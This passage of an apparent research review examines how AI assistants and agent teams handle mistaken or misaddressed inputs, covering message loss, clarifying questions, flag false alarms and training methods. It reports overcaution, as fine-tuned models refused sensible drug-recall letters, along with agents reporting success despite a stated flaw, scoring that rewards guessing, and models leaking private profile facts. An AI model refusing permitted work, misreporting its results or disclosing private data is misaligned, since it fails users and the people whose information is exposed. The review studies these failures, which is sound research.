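| A request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Results never arrived or missed a deadline | 0% |

If a message never arrives, the next agent is left waiting and the problem soon becomes obvious, but if only part of it arrives, the agent can carry on. In one run, the agent responsible for checking results accepted a message that was missing three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was correct, and the run failed only because the task also required the evidence, so a silent failure doesn't always mean a wrong answer. The overall figure of 20.7% depends on how many faults of each kind the researchers introduced, so it doesn't estimate how often systems in everyday use fail silently.

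### Why a second route helped

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of organizing a team. In the sequential layout, a worker passes its results to a verifier, which passes them to the agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the worker its task, checks the results and makes the decision. The flat layout is like the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its results directly to the deciding agent.

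Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. When results were lost on their way to the verifier, the deciding agent in a flat team still had its own copy, which raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points over the other layouts. When the fault came before the results were sent separately to the verifier and the deciding agent, both received the same damaged results, and the flat layout changed the success rate by less than one point.

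The gap between 53% and 3% also depends on which faults were tested. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main comparison affected the worker's results on their way to the next agent, which is where the second route helps. A system that mostly lost requests on their way to the worker would gain little from that route.

Changing the model made much less difference than changing the layout. In a matched set of runs, switching to a different model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat layout fixed between 19.3% and 27.0%. But the failures that remained in flat teams were harder to detect, because about half were silent, compared with fewer than a fifth in sequential teams.

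Some teams recovered from a lost message by looking at the source again. In one group of tasks on a website's administration pages, 110 runs lost a message carrying data from the site. In 82 of those runs, the agents later received another table from the site, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The researchers then built this kind of recovery into the receiving agent's software, which checked whether the required evidence had arrived and, if not, fetched it again from the source. In one set of tests, this raised the success rate after partial messages from 55.6% to 100%. The check never triggered an unnecessary fetch when the messages were sound.

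When the same fault also damaged the newly fetched evidence, sequential teams failed all 18 runs with or without the check. Asking the agent that sent the damaged results for another copy doesn't help either if its own copy is damaged. To use the check, designers also have to know in advance what each message should contain. They can list the evidence that a shopping task requires, but nobody has such a list for the sales manager's emails.

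### When an earlier agent is wrong

A message can reach the right agent intact and still be wrong because the agent that wrote it made a mistake. One might expect the receiving agent to notice the mistake if it has the evidence to work out the answer itself.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of agents. The first drafted an answer, and the second received the draft along with the evidence it needed. The researchers used five models as the second agent, including the now old GPT-4o mini, and compared each model's answers to five sets of questions with and without the draft.

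In 2,667 cases, the second agent could answer correctly without the draft. After seeing the draft, it got 297 of those (11.1%) wrong. For one combination of model and question set, the rate was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these changes and found that in 77 (94%) the agent had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

Two people read 60 records of the stronger models' reasoning and found that the agents cited relevant evidence and then followed the draft anyway. This resembles what models did on the mechanics problems where they stated a flaw and still reported success. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no measurable difference on one set of questions. Telling the agent to put the evidence first didn't reduce the errors either.

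A developer could try to remove wrong drafts before the second agent sees them, but might also remove correct ones by mistake. Removing a wrong draft raised the second agent's accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the questions, while removing a correct one lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points.

| Questions | Drafts that were wrong | Gain from removing a wrong draft | Share of removed drafts that must be wrong to break even |
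|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 61% | 10.9 points | About 66% |
| Questions that combine several Wikipedia articles | 13% | 1.7 points | About 94% |

The break-even shares follow from the gains and losses. If removing a wrong draft gains 10.9 points and removing a correct one loses 20.7, a developer needs to remove about two wrong drafts for every correct one to break even. The second row is less certain because it is based on only 16 wrong drafts. Having a different model answer the question after a wrong draft was removed raised accuracy by a further 11 to 24 points.

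Removing a wrong draft can also remove useful information. On one set of questions where Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts, wrong drafts lowered the second agent's score by 23 points on questions it could answer alone. They raised its score by 19 points on questions it couldn't answer alone, mostly because the right answer appeared in the draft's reasoning before the wrong conclusion.

To flag the error, the second agent would keep the draft and warn whoever reads it next. It might report that the draft gives 1947 while the supplied article gives 1974. Gong and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results don't show how often agents would report such a conflict. They found that telling the second agent exactly where the draft was wrong helped more than a general warning, which suggests that flags between agents should also be specific.

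### Private content the assistant was not meant to see

Some misaddressed messages do most of their damage when somebody repeats them. Suppose a manager shares an assistant with her team in a group channel and pastes in a paragraph about an employee's medical leave that she meant to send to the head of personnel. The lawyers' rules suggest that the assistant should tell her about the mistake and avoid acting on the content or passing it on.

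The assistant should flag the message to its sender quickly, because she may be able to delete it before her team reads it. But describing the message in the flag would draw attention to what she wants to hide. "Your last message may have been meant for someone else" is enough, and the assistant should send it privately if the software allows.

An assistant can't follow the D.C. rule and leave the message unread, because a model has to process a message before it can judge whom it was for. It can do what Arizona asks of lawyers and leave things as they are, so it shouldn't update the leave calendar, save the paragraph to its memory or hand it to another agent. If it has already done any of these things, it should tell her, because otherwise she may think that deleting the message solved the problem. As with the salary file, waiting does little harm even if the assistant has misjudged her,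 because she can tell it to go ahead.

Models don't reliably withhold private information. In a second experiment, Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave the agent profiles of the people in the room. Only half of the facts in each profile had come up in conversation. One person then asked the agent about the other. When the agent had only the questioner's profile, 3.3% of Qwen3.6's replies included a fact that the other person hadn't revealed. These must have been lucky guesses. When it had both profiles, the figure was 45.3%, and for Mistral Small 3.2 it was 25.9%. When Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend her time, Qwen3.6 replied that Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television, neither of which had come up.

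The models almost never confused one person's facts with the other's, so their mistake was in what they shared. The researchers then tried two instructions with Qwen3.6. The milder one told it to use only what a person had said aloud. The stricter one told it that each profile was confidential, and that it should say it didn't know when asked about anything the person hadn't said aloud.

| Instruction | Unrevealed facts: replies that disclosed one | Revealed facts: questions answered |
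|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Milder | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Stricter | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The stricter instruction prevented most of the disclosures but also made the model refuse to discuss things that everyone in the room had already heard. An assistant that reacted this way to a stray message might refuse to talk about the employee at all, even when a colleague only wanted to know which project he was working on.

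This evidence is indirect. The profiles held ordinary facts, such as how someone travels or what they eat, and models may be more careful with medical information. The researchers also supplied the profiles on purpose. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model that receives a secret by mistake will repeat it later in the conversation or to another user.

The assistant's duties are less clear when it works for the person who received the message. Suppose an assistant sorts a lawyer's inbox and finds an email that the opposing lawyer meant for his own client. If the assistant summarizes it with the rest of her mail, she will learn the contents before she learns of the mistake. If it tells her only that the email looks misdirected, she can notify the sender without reading it. In Washington she would then have to leave it unread, although the wording of the rule doesn't settle whether she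 counts as having read it if her assistant has.

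## What flags and questions cost the people who receive them

An assistant that sorts a lawyer's inbox will sometimes warn her that an email looks misdirected when the sender did mean it for her. Each false alarm takes a little of her time, and after enough of them she may stop reading the warnings. How often the warnings are right depends on how well the assistant detects mistakes and on how common mistakes are.

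### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1% of an assistant's inputs are mistaken, and the assistant flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 mistaken ones, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. With the same error rates, a much larger share of its flags would be right where mistakes are more common.

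| Share of inputs that are mistaken | Correct flags per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The last row matches a paired test, which, as with the database questions, makes a detector look better than it would in everyday use.

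Catching more mistakes would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If 1% of inputs contain mistakes, an assistant that caught every mistake but had a 5% false-alarm rate would still be right in only 17% of its flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, without catching more mistakes, would raise that share to 48%.

Some checks produce almost no false alarms. Software that counts attachments can detect that the secretary's report is missing, so that flag will nearly always be right, however rare missing reports are. No such check exists for the "not" that may be missing from the message about the salary file, so an assistant that queries messages like that one will also query many that are correct.

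### Doctors and prescription alerts

Medicine is the best-studied parallel. Many hospitals use prescribing software that warns a doctor when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors in one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020.

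Many overrides were sensible. In most of the reviewed studies, pharmacists or doctors later judged whether each override in a set was appropriate. The table shows the lowest and highest figures for four kinds of alert.

| Alert about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
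| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

When doctors overrode a drug warning, they most often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. But they also dismissed warnings they should have heeded. All five of the studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

Researchers blame part of this on alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more they see it. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, fatigue with one type of alert may also make doctors less responsive to other types. The review describes two large medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise is consistent with fatigue, although the alerts or the patients may also have changed.

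There is less evidence on what reduces overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that were linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Doctors there overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts, close to the bottom of the range for such alerts. But the paper doesn't compare rates before and after the screening, and the setting alone can make a large difference. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57% on general wards. Even with screening, reviewers judged about a third of a sample of 496 overrides to be inappropriate, though the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

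Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by potential harm, explaining why each one appeared and giving a clear recommendation. They also advise using "hard stops", alerts that the doctor can't simply dismiss, sparingly. A hard stop lowers the override rate whether or not the alert is right, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the alerts have improved.

Prescribing alerts differ from an assistant's flags in several ways. A doctor who answers "will monitor" usually meant to prescribe the drug and knew the risk, so the alert was about her judgment, not a slip. When an assistant asks the sales manager whether he meant "do not send", it is checking for a slip, and he knows the answer at once. Prescribing software also applies fixed rules, while an assistant can take the conversation into account and put its flag inside a useful reply. Finally, the software records every override, but there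 is no record when a chat user skips a note, so a developer might not find out that users had stopped reading the notes.

The override rates therefore can't predict how many flags chat users would ignore, but they do show that trained people will dismiss most warnings, even with a patient's safety at stake, when most warnings don't change what they should do. This matters for disclosed repair, which protects the user only if she reads the note.

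### Friction in ordinary conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford studied how often chat users run into trouble, using 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's software labelled the conversations and gave the researchers only group totals.

They found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. They defined it as anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal, including incomplete requests, wrong answers, misunderstandings and rounds of clarification. The user alone caused 19.4% of it, nearly always by leaving something out. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%). In the other 42.0%, the model misinterpreted a request because it was incomplete. This happened in about one in five of all the conversations.

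The researchers called friction productive when it led to clarification, refinement or learning, as when someone debugging a program came to understand the bug. Productive friction was most common in demanding work such as drafting legal documents, debugging software and developing a brand.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Those who challenged the model's reasoning reached a productive outcome 81.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those who corrected a factual error. Rewording the request worked less well, and 19.8% of those attempts ended unproductively. That share was 40.4% when users removed an image and tried again. Telling the model what is wrong seems to help, but the users who did so may have been more expert or had problems that were easier to fix.

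The study can't show whether Claude raised too many flags or too few. A helpful clarifying question and a wrong answer can both count as friction, and the researchers didn't report flags separately. If Claude silently corrected a request wrongly and the user didn't notice, the conversation might show no friction. The 42.0% suggests Claude could have asked more questions, but those requests were mostly vague rather than mistaken.

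The labels are also uncertain. The researchers refined their instructions for each label on ten conversations from a different collection until the model's labels matched their own on all ten. They couldn't check the labels against the Claude.ai conversations.

### Whether people welcome questions

People seem to like clarifying questions that are few and relevant. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) reports that people strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests over ordinary assistants. But a question may change how carefully people read the answer.

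In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people on everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the requirements shown on the screen. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself, then recommended one that matched her preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

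| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of the people who answered questions found them an extra effort, and the group rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Yet they accepted more of the assistant's faulty answers, including 60% of those with a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with the parts it had asked about.

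Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted these users' preferences better. The two groups also didn't differ reliably in how often they pointed out the faults, and nobody was actually affected by a lock arriving late. Still, asking a question has downsides beyond the time the user spends answering it. If the sales manager has just confirmed that he meant "do not send", he may be less likely to notice that the assistant is holding back the wrong contract.

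It is harder to say how many questions people will tolerate. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) had two people compare pairs of conversations and judge which placed the greater burden on the user. They generally chose the one with more questions. They also tended to choose the one with less useful questions, but the length of the questions made almost no difference. This suggests that one long, useful question is less of a burden than three short, pointless ones. But the study had only two judges, so it doesn't show when ordinary users would lose patience.

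Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected real coding sessions from open-source developers for *SWE-chat*. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Many of those failures were probably ordinary bugs that asking would not have prevented.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, 35% of the time it was to have the user choose between approaches, and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

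### What questions add to coding tasks

Asking can greatly improve the result when a request leaves out a lot. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before writing code. The table shows how many of the finished programs passed every test.

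| Model | No questions | Could ask the client | Had all the requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost when requests were incomplete. The best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks when it could ask questions. But the simulated client had every requirement and was always available, and a second model checked its replies, whereas real clients forget things and are sometimes unavailable.

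Every request in that test was incomplete, so asking was never a mistake. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave older models a mix of complete and incomplete bug reports. Asking raised success on the incomplete ones by up to 74%, but many models couldn't tell which reports were incomplete. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the incomplete reports and only 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama 3.1 70B asked on 94% and 93%, so a question from it was almost no evidence that a report was incomplete.

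Asking more questions doesn't always help. In Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig's *Asking What Matters* (2026), success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. A small model the researchers had trained to ask questions averaged 3.0 per task and matched the results of GPT-5, which averaged 5.1. The researchers also found that users can more easily answer questions about what they have seen. Someone reporting a bug can say which web address appears in the error message, but probably not what state the program's cache is in.

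Agents also ask many unnecessary questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with the requirements. Even a sensible question can lead to failure if the agent asks it too early. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so the agent failed every time. If it had looked at the site first, it could have told them which year was available.

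All these tests concern missing information. A question about a slip should usually be quicker to answer, but slips are rarer than missing information, so a larger share of questions about them would be false alarms.

### Writers who may get more false alarms

An assistant that looks for surprising wording will flag some people's writing more often than others'. In parts of Yorkshire, "while" can mean "until", so a sales manager there might write, "Don't send it while I've fixed the prices." The sentence is correct in his dialect, but an assistant that expects standard English may flag it as a mistake. Second-language writers may leave out articles or choose an unusual preposition, and people with dyslexia may swap letters or use a word that sounds like the right one. Novelists and software testers may also be flagged more often, because they write odd things on purpose.

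None of these studies can show whether some groups of writers get more false alarms than others. Zheng and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, and the coding tests above used language models as clients.

Developers should check how often an assistant flags each group of users' inputs, as well as what share of those flags are right. Suppose a writer with dyslexia sends mistaken inputs three times as often as the average user in the first example, and the assistant also wrongly flags his correct inputs at three times the rate. Out of 10,000 inputs, he would get 1,725 flags instead of 585. About 16% of them would be right, almost the same share as for the average user. A developer who checked only that share would conclude that the assistant treated both writers equally, although it interrupted one of them nearly three times as often.

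The writer with dyslexia also sends more messages with real mistakes, so if the assistant flagged all mistakes by these writers less often, he would get less help with the ones that matter. It would be better for the assistant to ignore harmless misspellings and still ask before it acts on a wrong name or a missing "not".

Writers of fiction and test data can tell the assistant once that the oddities are deliberate, and it should remember this for the rest of the job. It seems less fair to expect the Yorkshire manager to announce his dialect before giving an instruction. The assistant can spare him this by confirming that it will hold the contract back, without commenting on his wording.

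### How to word a flag

How much time a false alarm wastes depends largely on how the flag is worded. The assistant that raises 585 flags on 10,000 inputs is right about 90 of them. If each mistake it catches saves the user 10 minutes, the flags save 900 minutes in total. The times per flag below are invented.

| Form of the flag | User's time per flag | Total time for 585 flags |
|---|---|---|
| A note beside the answer | 3 seconds | 29 minutes |
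| A question that offers the likely reading | 30 seconds | 293 minutes |
| A refusal, after which the user rewrites the request | 2 minutes | 1,170 minutes |

This assistant saves people time when it flags inputs with notes or questions, even though 85% of its flags are wrong, but it wastes more time than it saves when it refuses instead.

A good flag names the fault and offers the likely reading. The assistant could tell the researcher who asked for the nonexistent Hartley survey, "There's no Hartley survey in the folder, so I've summarised the Hartney one," and then give the summary. If she meant the Hadley survey, she can see what went wrong and say so. If the assistant instead replied, "I can't complete this request because the file reference is invalid," she would have to find the problem, correct it and ask again, even if the assistant had guessed the right file. Zheng and colleagues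 cite a 2019 study by Ashktorab and colleagues in which chatbots seemed to take less effort to use when they explained what they hadn't understood and offered options.

The first reply is also about the folder, not her typing, so it would still be right if a colleague had renamed the file.

When the assistant has to wait for an answer, it can still put its best guess in the question. For the lunch order, it could ask, "This looks like a lunch order. Did you mean to send it to someone else?" The programmer can then answer yes or no. If she did want it as test data, she can correct the false alarm with one word.

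## How the behaviour can be trained and tested

An assistant is unlikely to learn to ask the programmer about her lunch order if its developer doesn't reward it for asking. Most of the well-known tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer, a question or a warning that something looks wrong.

### Why guessing pays

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model always gains by guessing when a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from giving it and none from admitting that it doesn't know. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in a test of short factual questions and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly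 higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, lists ten popular tests. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth's grading scale may rank that answer below one with made-up claims.

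The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. The tester picks a confidence level, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

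| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 − (0.25 × 3) = 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 − (0.1 × 3) = 0.6 | 0 |

The 2025 version mistakenly gives the penalty for this level as 2. With that penalty, answering would raise the model's expected score whenever it was more than two-thirds sure.

Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some exam papers do, so that the model can judge how sure it needs to be. They tried this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce invented answers, having each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered every model's score (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), which gives developers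 a reason not to use it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's score (Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55).

When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double check. They would have done better by declining every question, so telling a model the penalty doesn't by itself make it careful enough.

### Scoring flags

For mistaken inputs, this scheme needs a change. It gives nothing for declining to answer, but a flag on a faulty input is the right reply and should earn a point. Suppose that "faulty" means the sender would be unhappy if the assistant followed the input as written, and that the tester gives these scores:

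| | Sound input | Faulty input |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it without a flag | 1 | −3 |
| Flags it | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of a fault is 20%, both replies have an expected score of 0.2. The model scores higher by flagging when the chance is above 20%, and by doing the work when it is below. It should therefore flag the message about the salary file, where the chance of a missing "not" was about one in three. A tester could also give part of a point for a sound input that the model both answered and flagged, because a note wastes less of the sender's time than a refusal.

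The penalty can vary with the stakes, but only up to a point. The researcher's survey data would take 600 minutes to replace, so the assistant was supposed to ask unless the chance of a misreading was below 1 in 1,200. To set the break-even point there, the tester would have to deduct 1,198 points for a wrong deletion. One such error would cancel more than a thousand good replies, and the final score would depend mostly on luck, so it makes more sense to count severe errors separately.

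The mix of sound and faulty inputs matters as much as the points given for each response. Most ordinary tests contain only sound items, so a model can't gain anything by flagging. BullshitBench contains only faulty ones, so a model that objects to everything gets full marks.

### Teaching models to reject illogical requests

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025) tested how far instructions and training can change this behaviour. Five models, all now old, were asked for persuasive letters telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take its generic equivalent instead, or the reverse. The requests made no sense because both names refer to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

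GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini nevertheless wrote all 50 letters. When told that they could reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 and GPT-4 rejected 32, but the two Llama models hardly changed. Another prompt combined this permission with an instruction to recall how the two names were related before replying.

| Model | Requests rejected, no hints | Requests rejected, both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
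| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |

The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, also began to reject most requests, but usually without giving the right reason, so a patient who had confused two names would learn little from the rejection.

The instruction to recall the names works only if the developer knows in advance which fact the user will get wrong, so nobody could write one for every slip in the sales manager's emails. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 300 illogical drug requests, each paired with a good rejection that a larger model had written using both hints.

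On cancer drugs that were not in the training set, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini rejected all of the illogical requests, up from 12% before fine-tuning, and gave the correct reason for 79%. Llama 3 8B went from rejecting 30% to 99%. Both models also improved on requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so they had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

Scores on ten general and medical tests barely changed. But when the researchers gave the models 20 sensible requests, such as letters about real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini carried out only 15 and Llama 3 8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models always explained their refusals, but a hospital that needed to send recall letters would probably disagree. Because the sample is small, GPT-4o mini's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, though even 9% would be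 a nuisance for users.

This probably happened because all 300 training examples were illogical, so a model could get every one right by learning to reject any request that resembled them. The general tests couldn't reveal the problem because exam questions rarely prompt a model to refuse.

### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

The usual training method may also make it harder to teach a model to ask a question instead of refusing. In this method, people compare two possible replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters favour complete answers over questions because they can't see how the conversation would continue.

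One training method scores a clarifying question by simulating the rest of the conversation. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, answer the model's question, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. The question earns credit for every user who gets the answer they wanted. Suppose four people ask about "football", two meaning soccer and two meaning the American game. A direct answer about soccer satisfies two of them, while a good question can satisfy all four. If the question and the direct answer satisfy equally many users, the method favours the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

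With Llama 3 as the base, models trained with this method asked better questions, scoring 36.5 on a measure of how well the final answers matched what users expected, compared with 30.9 for training on ordinary ratings. But those models asked a question every time. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to choose between asking and answering, its choice matched human judgments of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. The model did better at recognizing when its own direct answer would be right, so it had learned something about when to ask, but not much about which questions were ambiguous.

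*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewarded replies for their effect on later turns. GPT-4o mini played the user for up to three more turns, and the reward depended on how well the task went, how little the user had to read, and how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the code at once and added steps the user hadn't asked for, which removed punctuation and common words. That answer scored higher on immediate helpfulness than a reply that asked what the user wanted, but lower on the reward based on later turns.

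In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with its base model. People took longer than with either model when they used an untrained version that Wu and colleagues had only prompted to ask more questions. One person complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test set, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, about 17% of its requests for clarification would be necessary, compared with 16% before training. The model had become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but this improvement mostly resulted in more requests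 rather than a larger share of necessary ones.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for what each question contributes with a bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous. With only the first reward, the model asked useful questions but rarely, while the bonus alone made it ask more often but less usefully. Combining the two worked best, though the tests used only small models and a simulated user who always cooperated.

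Examples alone may not be enough to teach a model to ask good questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model that matched GPT-5 while asking fewer questions. They began with 3,000 examples made from real bug reports with details removed. After this stage, the model often asked about things the report already contained, and it used stock questions that would have suited any report. They dealt with both problems in a second stage, which rewarded the qualities they wanted in a question.

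All of this research concerns vague requests, and slips need to be simulated differently. A simulated user who has left something out can supply it when asked. One who has dropped a "not" should believe the instruction was correct until the assistant says how it read the message or something goes wrong. If the contract goes out with last year's prices, the manager may not hear about it for days, but these simulations last only a few turns. A developer would have to make the reward account for errors the user discovers later. Otherwise, the model will learn that a wrong guess carries no penalty as long as the user says thank you.

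### Building pairs of sound and faulty inputs

A developer could make suitable training material by taking real inputs, with permission, damaging a copy of each and keeping the original.

| Mistake | Faulty version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing word | "do send it to the client until I've fixed them" | "do not send it to the client until I've fixed them" |
| Wrong recipient | Priya's appraisal, addressed to Peter | Priya's appraisal, addressed to Priya |
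| Cut file | A contract that stops halfway through clause 9 | The whole contract |
| Misaddressed message | A lunch order typed into a coding assistant | The same order, after the user has asked the assistant to save some sample orders |

The sound versions are meant to prevent what happened with the drug letters. The last row uses the same message in two contexts, so the model can't succeed by learning to treat lunch orders as suspicious.

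Some edits don't produce a usable example. If a developer removes the "not" from "do not share the salary file", a head of personnel might well write the resulting sentence and mean it. If the training set always treats it as a mistake, the model will learn to query every instruction to share a file. Labelling each item by the best reply, given everything the assistant can see, is safer than labelling it by whether somebody edited it. For the salary file, the best reply is a question, even if the sender meant what she wrote.

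Checking the labels takes a lot of work. To build most of their database test, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 generate 15,192 flawed questions. Only 2,248 (about 15%) passed review by another model and then by humans. Ambiguous questions were especially hard to produce, and only 200 of 4,280 attempts were usable.

The target replies need checking too. The person or model that writes them has usually seen the original version, and may include something in the flag that the assistant couldn't have known. If the faulty version no longer mentions Schedule B, a model trained to reply "Schedule B is missing" would learn to guess. Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed questions of this kind, which named things that appeared only in the full bug report.

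### What a model might learn instead

Even with correct labels, a model may find an easier way to tell the versions apart. If every damaged file is exactly 2,000 words long, the model can learn to flag files of that length. If the only word ever missing is "not", it may ignore a missing "except". If a language model has rewritten all the faulty messages but the sound ones remain as people typed them, the trained model can learn to flag smooth prose. Lin and colleagues left their original questions unchanged, so training on pairs made the same way would carry this risk.

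One remedy is to make harmless edits to the sound versions as well, so that signs of editing no longer predict a fault. The developer can delete a "please", change the recipient to another person who should get the appraisal, or cut an appendix irrelevant to the question. If a language model rewrites the faulty message, it should rewrite the sound one too.

The developer can also look for such shortcuts directly. In the appraisal example, the evidence of a mistake is that earlier messages were about Priya. If the model still picks out the faulty version after the developer removes those messages, it must be using some other cue.

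A test on real mistakes would be more convincing than one on artificial mistakes. Users sometimes follow a message with "sorry, wrong window" or "I meant don't send it", which shows that the first message was a mistake. These examples contain no traces of artificial editing, but they include only mistakes that the sender noticed, so a developer would still need artificial examples of unnoticed ones.

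The proportion of faulty inputs in the training set can also mislead a model. If half are faulty, the model may learn to flag odd phrasing that is nearly always harmless in everyday use, where mistakes are rarer. To counter this, the developer can add many more sound inputs or penalise false alarms more heavily.

### Two existing tests

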